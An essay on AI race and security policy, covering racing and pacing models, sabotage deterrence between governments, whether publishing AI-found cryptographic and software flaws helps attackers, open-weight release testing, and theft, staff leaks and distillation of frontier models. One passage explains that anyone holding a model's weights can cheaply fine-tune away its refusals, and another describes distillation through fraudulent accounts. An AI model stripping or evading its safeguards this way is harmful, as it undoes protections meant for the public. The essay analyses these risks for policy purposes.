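In both models a disaster hurts everyone. Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* gives every team a payoff of zero if a disaster occurs, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. The models differ in what the competitors stand to win and whether they can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, one team wins a single prize and each team makes one choice. A leader that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its precautions, because it can't offer to slow down or see whether the rival accepts. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms earn profits throughout, and each can react when it learns that the other has stopped.

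The present AI industry looks more like the one *Racing to Ruin* models. Several companies sell competing models, earn money from them while developing the next ones, and adjust their plans when a competitor does something new. But the paper models only two firms, and in an agreement among five, each firm would have four rivals to doubt instead of one.

*Racing to the Precipice* would fit a fast intelligence explosion better than it fits today's race. If a lead of a few weeks decided who controlled superintelligence, the leader would choose only once how much safety testing to do, and its rivals would have no time to respond. Information about rivals that helps companies slow down today could then encourage them to cut corners at the end of the race.

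Companies that pause can also start again. *Racing to Ruin* rules this out, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm change its speed at any time. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than AI could. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means developing their systems exactly as fast as safety research allows. They can sustain this with the threat that if either firm breaks away, both will race from then on.

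They also consider the case where a firm can hide its internal models until it deploys them, so it could break away in secret and build up a lead before its rival found out. If the hazard is low, pacing never lasts, and if it is high, pacing can last however long the firms hide their models. In between, pacing can last only if the firms reveal their models soon enough.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, that progress affects profits at the same rates as before, and that firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Suppose too that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Their equations then give these results:

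| Hazard while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest time firms can hide models without making pacing impossible |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | Pacing is impossible even without hiding |
| 15% a year | About 14 months |
| 20% a year | About four and a half years |
| 25% a year or more | No limit |

The exact periods depend on the numbers chosen, but concealment does the most harm when the danger is moderate. In practice, the companies' beliefs about the danger are what matter, and companies that thought the risk was small would race however well they could see each other. Openness does not always ensure restraint. Racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard if the firms hide their models for any length of time, and even if they hide nothing, it remains one unless the hazard is high, which in this example means above 25% a year.

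Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could reveal internal progress before deployment and so make pacing easier to sustain. How they report might matter as much as whether they do. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing its latest scores. Rivals would then learn that it was safe to hold back, but less about how close the race was, which is the information that does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*. They could still infer something about the race, since an agreed pace implies something about how capable the models are. This kind of reporting would also give the public less information than the internal scores that Kokotajlo wants companies to publish.

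### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments might respond to a rival's progress by attacking its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares this to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. It calls the AI version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The attacks might start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate the rest. The clearest trigger would be what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion",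 in which AI systems do AI research without human help.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a project before it is finished, so a government has to know how far its rivals have got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that it often won't know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm might matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when its rival is only building a national cloud service. Each side would also know that the other might strike by mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

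False alarms could easily outnumber real threats. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies recognise 80% of those but also raise the alarm about 10% of the harmless projects. Only about 30% of alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project. If inspectors could reduce the false alarms to 1% of harmless projects, about 80% of alarms would be correct. The country under inspection would benefit too, because its ordinary data centres would be less likely to be attacked.

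A government might still refuse to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give other governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because without inspections a government can't detect what it is threatening to punish, so its threat isn't credible. The government could threaten other assets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail and more likely to lead to war. MIRI also doubts that automated AI research is a clear enough trigger, because AI systems are taking over research gradually. It would rather draw the line earlier, at more visible things such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power.

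Deterrence might also encourage secrecy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would protect its AI projects against attack, threaten massive retaliation, and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced the projects are. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. If several governments reasoned this way, the threat of sabotage would make it harder for them to get the information they need about their rivals' progress.

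*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to Hendrycks's critics. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. MAIM would add agreed steps, regular talks about which activities would provoke an attack, and eventually inspections. They reject the idea that governments need precise red lines, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested it by taking down its power grid. They also say that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

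Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing about the danger of a race without rules, but less so about whether governments will be able to see enough for MAIM to work. They say that a country that protects its projects against attack and refuses to be transparent gives others good evidence that it means harm. But developers also hide their work for ordinary commercial reasons, and a foreign government may not be able to tell the difference. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of how long a recursion would take also matters a great deal, since a faster one could finish before a rival had confirmed that it was happening. A later section covers how well governments can detect such projects.

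### Evidence that would settle the question

If *Racing to the Precipice* is right, a company will shorten its safety testing when it learns that a rival is much closer than it thought, and test for longer when it learns that the rival is far behind. Researchers could have tested this when Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model stronger than Mythos 5, but they would have needed to know how much testing its competitors had planned before the announcement and how much they did afterwards. Evaluators inside several companies could collect those records and compare them after each such announcement.

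To test the more hopeful models, a company would have to pause in a way that its rivals could verify. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the training delay it reported, so its competitors' reaction is weak evidence. A company could instead let outside evaluators confirm when it had stopped and report this to its competitors within days. If the competitors slowed down soon afterwards, that would be good evidence that visibility makes the race safer. If they acknowledged that the pause was real but used the time to catch up, that would suggest that companies need binding rules as well as information.

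Governments could learn something about MAIM without attacking anyone by holding a joint exercise in which one side disguises a research project among ordinary commercial ones and the other tries to find it. The number of harmless projects the searchers wrongly identified would matter as much as whether they found the real one.

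## Does publishing dangerous results help attackers or defenders more?

Criminals and hostile governments can read whatever a developer publishes, and some true findings would help them do damage. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It can be dangerous to publish specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, to share a general idea, or to draw attention to something people already know.

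### When publication favours defenders

The same publication can also help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe factors that decide which side gains more, including whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would make the same discovery anyway. Publication mostly helps defenders if a good defence exists and attackers would soon find the weakness themselves, but it mostly helps attackers if there is no defence and they would otherwise not know about the weakness. When both sides can use the information, the side that can act on it faster has the advantage.

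Software flaws are a favourable case for publication. Researchers who find one usually tell the software's maker in private, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The maker writes the fix once and can send it to every user at almost no cost. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from this practice, and warned that the practice might not suit AI research. For example, if someone publishes a better way to imitate a person's voice from a short recording, criminals can use it to telephone that person's parents and ask for money, and a software update won't make the parents harder to fool.

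A private warning works only if defenders fix the weakness before an attacker finds it independently. If attackers find such a weakness at a steady average rate of once every *T* years, and defenders need *D* years to fix it, the chance that an attacker finds it first is 1 − e^(−*D*/*T*).

| Time defenders need | Attackers find it in 5 years on average | In 1 year | In 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
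| 2 weeks | 0.8% | 4% | 21% |
| 7 months | 11% | 44% | 97% |
| 4 years | 55% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Two weeks might be enough for an urgent software fix, while an organisation may need years to replace its encryption. AI probably moves the world towards the right of the table, because attackers can use similar tools to look for the same weaknesses. AI can also help defenders write a fix, but it helps less with getting thousands of organisations to install it.

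### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic could publish a code-breaking result with little risk because no system in use depended on the method it attacked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a post-quantum method, designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. Publication gave attackers nothing and kept a weak design from becoming a standard.

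Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old codes.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported a more dangerous discovery in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses did not affect the official American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

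The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to go further and had asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a somewhat narrower request, that only small, tightly defined teams do such work, in close coordination with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

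Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to prepare, but distinguished this from slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades trying to break it in the open, and Goldwasser doubted that a few laboratories or one country could keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. She won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, but her argument can be judged separately from it.

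Whether she is right about a pause depends on how attackers would learn of the weaknesses. If attackers would find them on their own, a pause would only deprive defenders of warning. If they would mainly learn of them through leaks or thefts from the laboratories, each new finding gives them something else to steal, and the NSA's request makes more sense. The two companies made their discoveries separately and within months of each other, which suggests anyone with a similar model could do the same. But it's unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses, and without the dates outsiders can't tell how far apart the discoveries were.

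Faster repairs help in either case. Both companies now plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. If attackers needed five years on average to find the weakness, cutting the repair time from four years to seven months would reduce the chance that they found it first from 55% to 11%. Other organisations may take much longer. The NSA (2026) warned that some devices have cryptography built in so deeply that their owners may have to replace the hardware.

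The government had to reveal part of the secret to get other people to make repairs. On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The NSA also told the operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a mathematical curve that helps secure many web connections (Mowshowitz, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Google and Mozilla may have had other reasons, but a capable attacker can learn from announcements like these where to start looking. Bostrom's hazard of drawing attention is hard to avoid here, because defenders need to know which systems to replace.

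Publishing the method could remain dangerous even after everyone has replaced those systems. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If the weakness affects the encryption of messages, new cryptography will protect only messages sent from then on, and adversaries could still use the method to read the old ones they had collected. By contrast, an attacker gains little from learning about a software flaw once everyone has installed the fix.

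Caution also has drawbacks when a discovery turns out to be harmless. In November Anthropic privately showed a different set of results to outside cryptographers and the government. The main one was a way for a future quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but it worked better than known attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Rumours of a disaster spread for days before Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the secrecy "shameful" and blamed it for unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead blamed the commentators who would not wait.

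Glazer is right that the secrecy protected little in the end. But no one could be confident of that until outside cryptographers had checked the results, and a few weeks is a short delay for research that might have affected so much.

The cryptographers who reviewed the results asked AI companies to share which systems they had tried to break, which had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Defenders could then choose the systems that had survived the hardest tests, while attackers would mainly learn which systems weren't worth attacking. Even a complete list of the systems that had resisted would give something away. If a company named nine and said nothing about a tenth, people would suspect that it had broken the tenth.

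### Flaws in software

Even software flaws can become dangerous if private disclosure goes wrong. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and they tell its developers first, but word leaks before a fix is ready.

Website owners would then know they were in danger but have no fix to install. They could limit access to their sites until the fix arrived, which would protect them immediately but inconvenience their visitors.

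Releasing the fix would not end the danger, because if the language's source code is public, anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what its developers changed. Publishing a fix for open-source software therefore more or less reveals the flaw, and attackers can start working on an attack before every website owner has updated. Suppose half of the sites that are still vulnerable install the fix each week. If attackers need four weeks to turn the fix into an attack, about 6% of sites are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If AI lets them do it in three days, about 74% are still vulnerable.

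Some encouraging evidence comes from a report that CyberScoop cited in the summer of 2026. It found that the surge in newly discovered software flaws had not materially changed the level of threat across the internet.

Some defenders, though, respond more slowly than others. A large broadcaster can restrict its website within hours, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that staff are afraid to switch off. In August more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A publication that helps the average defender can still leave slower ones worse off.

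Developers can help the slower defenders by giving them the tools first. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its AI to look for software flaws. According to ITWeb, the project grew to around 200 organisations and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Such a head start lasts only until attackers have an equally capable model.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

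Publishing a model's weights could end defenders' head start, because a model that finds flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker. If the model can discover dangerous methods, releasing its weights also gives people more than publishing a single method would, because they can use it to look for many others, including some that nobody at the company has thought of.

The company also can't take the model back. It can publish a safer version, but the people it is most worried about have no reason to switch.

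Safeguards, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI are adding against code-breaking, do little once a model's weights are public. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the same weights that hold its knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can train the model a little more, on examples in which it does as it is told, to remove most of the refusals and keep the knowledge. This takes far less compute than the original training. Companies that sell access also run separate programs that check requests and answers, but people who run their own copy can leave these out.

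A developer who wants to release weights responsibly has to test what the model can do without its safeguards. Clark describes how the American start-up Thinking Machines did this in 2026 before releasing its open-weight model Inkling. Its staff tested for many harms, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also paired harmful requests with similar-looking innocent ones in 17 languages, since a model that refuses everything suspicious is not much use. Four outside organisations then tested the model: FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research for the risk of losing control of it, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users.

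Thinking Machines also trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. This is good evidence that releasing Inkling gave attackers very little they couldn't already get by downloading another model and removing its safeguards.

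Comparing a new open model with those already available is weaker evidence that open models are safe, because the models used for comparison keep improving. Suppose a test scores dangerous ability out of 100, and developers consider two models comparable if they score within five points of each other. If each new model scores four points more than the best one already available, every release passes. After ten releases, the best open model scores 40 points more than the best one did at the start, although each release was judged comparable to what was already available.

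The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Once one company has released a model that helps with biological weapons, every later company can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so on this reasoning their decisions largely determine what an American start-up can release.

Tests at release can also miss what people will later get a model to do. Clark gives the example of Intology, a start-up whose software directs other companies' models in doing AI research. On a test of how well AI can improve a small language model, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% with Intology's software. If such software made a model dangerous, the developer could restrict access to a paid model but could only warn people about an open-weight one.

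Training a model to comply with requests shows what it can already do, but does not teach it anything new. An attacker with money and expertise could train it further on specialist material, such as working attack programs, and get a more dangerous model than the one the developer tested.

Thinking Machines has suggested two ways to reduce these risks. One is to remove dangerous material, such as guides to building weapons, from the data before training, so that the model has less knowledge for anyone to unlock. This is hard to do without making the model worse at everything else. The other is to release a model in stages, first as a paid service, then as a service that lets customers train it further, and only then as weights. The company could watch what customers did at each stage and stop before releasing the weights, the only stage it can't reverse. Thinking Machines accepts that open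 release is safe only "if the ecosystem's defenses improve as quickly as the models do".

### Finding the point where publication stops being safe

Nobody has measured where that point is, but doing so would be fairly simple for software flaws. Researchers could record when each serious flaw or its fix became public, when an attack first worked against a deliberately vulnerable decoy server, and how many systems had installed the fix by then. If attacks usually began while most systems were still vulnerable, and real break-ins followed, developers would have good reason to give fixes privately to hospitals and other essential services before publishing them.

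For weaknesses in cryptography, we lack data on how long it takes someone else to make the same discovery. Companies could measure this without revealing their findings by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. Anyone with the text can check that it matches the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint. Each company would publish a dated fingerprint of every dangerous finding and release the text once it was safe. Outsiders could then see how often two companies had found the same thing, and how many months apart.

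A published fingerprint can give away a text that is easy to guess. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, during the November rumours Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's results, posted a fingerprint of the main paper's title. By the next morning someone had guessed the title and confirmed it by checking that the fingerprints matched. Adding a long random string to the title before calculating the fingerprint would have prevented this.

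Open weights need a test that does not become easier to pass as other models improve. Researchers could ask people without specialist training to attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous task, such as a laboratory procedure with a safe microbe. Some would have an open model trained to comply, and the rest only a search engine. Repeating this every year with the same task and the same search engine group for comparison would show the total help that open models give, which Thinking Machines' comparison leaves out.

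A similar test for hacking could give an early warning. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Government testers who can switch off a closed model's safeguards could have it attack copies of ordinary company networks, with the latest fixes installed and staff watching for intruders. If it got in, defenders would have about half a year to improve before an open model could probably do the same. The testers could repeat the attack shortly before a comparable open model was due for release. If the attack still succeeded, publishing the weights would give that ability to anyone with enough hardware to run them.

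## Does secrecy keep rivals behind?

Defenders can use a head start to repair their systems, and a developer can use it for safety work, but it lasts only until someone else has an equally capable model. A rival can steal the model or the methods behind it, learn from people who worked on it, train a copy on its answers, or build an equally capable model independently. Blocking one route may achieve little while the others stay open.

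### The Manhattan Project

The usual precedent in this debate is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. According to Tschirhart and Stockton's *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked the background of each one. The scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, lived with their families in a town that did not appear on any map. They could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

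The government also hid the project from most of Congress, which funded it. Officials hid the cost, about $2 billion, in the army's budget, and in 1944 they told a few congressional leaders about the project. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In 1943 the secretary of war asked him to stop looking into one of the project's plants, and he agreed. He learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

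The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked far better against Germany and Japan than against the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, approached them separately and did the same. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

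Secrecy can also alert rivals to the work it is meant to hide. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched a university library for foreign scientists' responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported plans for one, so the letter may not have been decisive.

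The United States had the bomb to itself for four years, a much longer lead than any AI company has today. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the two countries reached no agreement before the lead ended.

A stolen AI model would be more useful to a rival than the atomic bomb's design was to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists who had the design still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium. A file of model weights is the finished product, and anyone with enough chips can run it at once. Unlike a bomb in storage, a model can also reveal information to rivals without being stolen, because AI companies let millions of customers question it.

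Today's AI engineers would be hard to isolate the way the army isolated its physicists. Tschirhart and Stockton quote the policy researcher Dean Ball, who expects that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, answers that most staff never need direct access to the weights of the strongest model, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. Those rules would help protect the weights but would do less to protect the methods, which many more people need to know.

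### Theft from AI companies

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the fullest public account of security at the American laboratories. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and data-centre builders, and inspected a data centre with former special forces soldiers. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading laboratories, and that the United States should assume the Chinese government knew every algorithmic secret the laboratories then had.

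A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model weights. He said staff had reported the flaws but nobody fixed them for months. Data centres were also vulnerable, partly because they relied on Chinese-made parts that a hostile supplier could alter for spying or sabotage. Researchers said security had improved over the previous year but could not withstand an attack by a determined state. One expert thought that even protection against most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services would take a year and a half to two years. Several doubted that existing data centres could ever meet the highest security standard.

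The conclusion about China rests heavily on the judgement of anonymous officials, and the public version has many redactions, so readers cannot check it. Perrigo gives some firmer evidence in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reporting that the brothers learned of an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which thieves took intellectual property. OpenAI told him that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Theft therefore seems likely, but this evidence doesn't show how much it has helped the thieves progress.

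The companies have since tightened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its strongest model and requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights. It aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. OpenAI reportedly restricted which staff could see sensitive projects and cut some systems off from the internet. Both companies announced further restrictions when they disclosed their cryptography findings in December 2026.

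These defences matter most during a pause, because the finished weights stay on a server while the safety work goes on. If spies had a 10% chance of stealing them each month, the chance of a theft during a six-month pause would be 47%. At 2% a month, it would be 11%. A thief with enough chips would catch up immediately, and Harris and Harris point out that it could move ahead by adding its own discoveries.

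Security measures can also slow a company enough to erase the lead they protect. Harris and Harris expect a serious project to vet its staff's families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their phones, all of which would slow research. A company that worked 15% more slowly for two years would lose about three and a half months of progress, more than the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in Raschka's comparison.

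### Staff who talk or leave

Spies can learn secrets through conversation, without stealing files. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. People were telling the brothers, then independent researchers, about unreleased training runs as early as 2020.

An employee who joins a competitor must still keep the old employer's secrets, but nobody can easily tell whether a good idea was remembered from the old job. Movement of staff between the United States and China has so far mostly favoured the United States. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips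 for experiments. However, a few of those who returned to China now hold important posts, including chief executive of Moonshot AI and chief AI scientist at Tencent. A few people are enough to carry a valuable idea that takes only ten minutes to explain, although their knowledge goes out of date.

Stricter vetting could make this worse. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese government pressures researchers through relatives in China, and that some of its targets are American citizens. But according to Qian's figures, people of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. A project that excluded them would lose many of its best staff and give some of them a reason to work for a rival.

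### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, needs neither spies nor former employees. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly reduced their costs and development times. They think the Chinese government probably knew. China denies the accusations.

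*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, collects figures that Anthropic has published. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four companies. Operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million of them in 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might make as many, which helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

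It's less clear how much the copying contributed. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that distillation from Claude clearly played a part, but calls it "nothing close to the whole story" and gives much of the credit to the model's size.

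Distillation is better for following a leader than for overtaking one, because the copier sees examples of what a model can do but doesn't learn how its developer trained it. It also works only on models that outsiders can use. A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model internal, but then it gives up the income from selling access.

Companies that do sell access can make their answers less useful to copiers. They can hide a model's reasoning, or quietly send suspicious customers to a weaker model, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. These measures also don't stop foreign developers from buying records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, a practice described in Tom's Hardware's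 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Copying goes in both directions, since the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used a Chinese Kimi model to generate early training data for Inkling.

### Finding the same thing independently

Even a secret that never leaks can lose its value if someone else discovers it. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Academics in the United States discovered the same ideas and published them within a few years. By contrast, differential cryptanalysis, the NSA's code-breaking method described earlier, remained unpublished for more than fifteen years.

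Rediscovery is easier when people know that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later and described its own method, which included rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. This may not be purely rediscovery, since DeepSeek was accused of distilling OpenAI's models. But OpenAI had shown every competitor that the approach was worth pursuing, just as the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible.

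Blocking one route may not delay a rival much, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a rival would take two years on average to obtain a new ability through spies, two years through departing staff, one year through distillation and one year through its own research. If the four routes work independently and at steady rates, the rival will have the ability after four months on average. Shutting out every spy would extend that to slightly less than five months. Stopping spies, leaks and distillation would extend it to a year, and secrecy could not extend it further because the rival's own research would continue.

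### How far behind the rivals are

Recent estimates of the lead seem to contradict one another, partly because some measure it in benchmark points and others in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 3% on another benchmark.

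Such percentages depend heavily on the scale. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes that cover both Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi, the Chinese model, is 8% behind on the index Raschka used and 28% behind on the other, going by the scores in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Gaps in time are easier to interpret. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the leading closed models when Meta released its weights in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These figures do not suggest a steady trend. The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3 ranked third in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

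The lead is longer for some skills. The British AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI estimated, partly from tests that were not public, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. DeepSeek's own report had put the model roughly level with much newer American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

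The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation.

These figures measure how long a public model's abilities remain exclusive, not how long its methods stay secret, since a rival may match a score by another method. They also understate the leader's advantage, because the leader has a model before releasing it. If a company uses a model internally for four months before release and a rival matches it three months after release, the rival is seven months behind.

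Chips account for part of the lead. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also found that the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh as much computing power would be about two years behind if computing power alone determined progress, but Chinese developers are only months behind. The comparison is crude because American chips are divided among several competing companies and millions of customers, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. It still suggests that ideas and abilities reach China much faster than chips do.

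### Does weak security slow the race?

Some people think better security could make the race worse. If anyone could steal a model as soon as its developer finished training it, nobody would profit from building one, and investment would dry up. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have more reason to race.

Current spending does not support the idea that the risk of theft deters investment. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford, the same year that Harris and Harris described the laboratories as easy targets. Investors may underestimate the danger, but they may also have good reasons to ignore it. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model does not usually take the company's customers, who pay for reliable service and access to chips as well as the weights. Moonshot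 and Amazon even spend heavily on models whose weights they give away.

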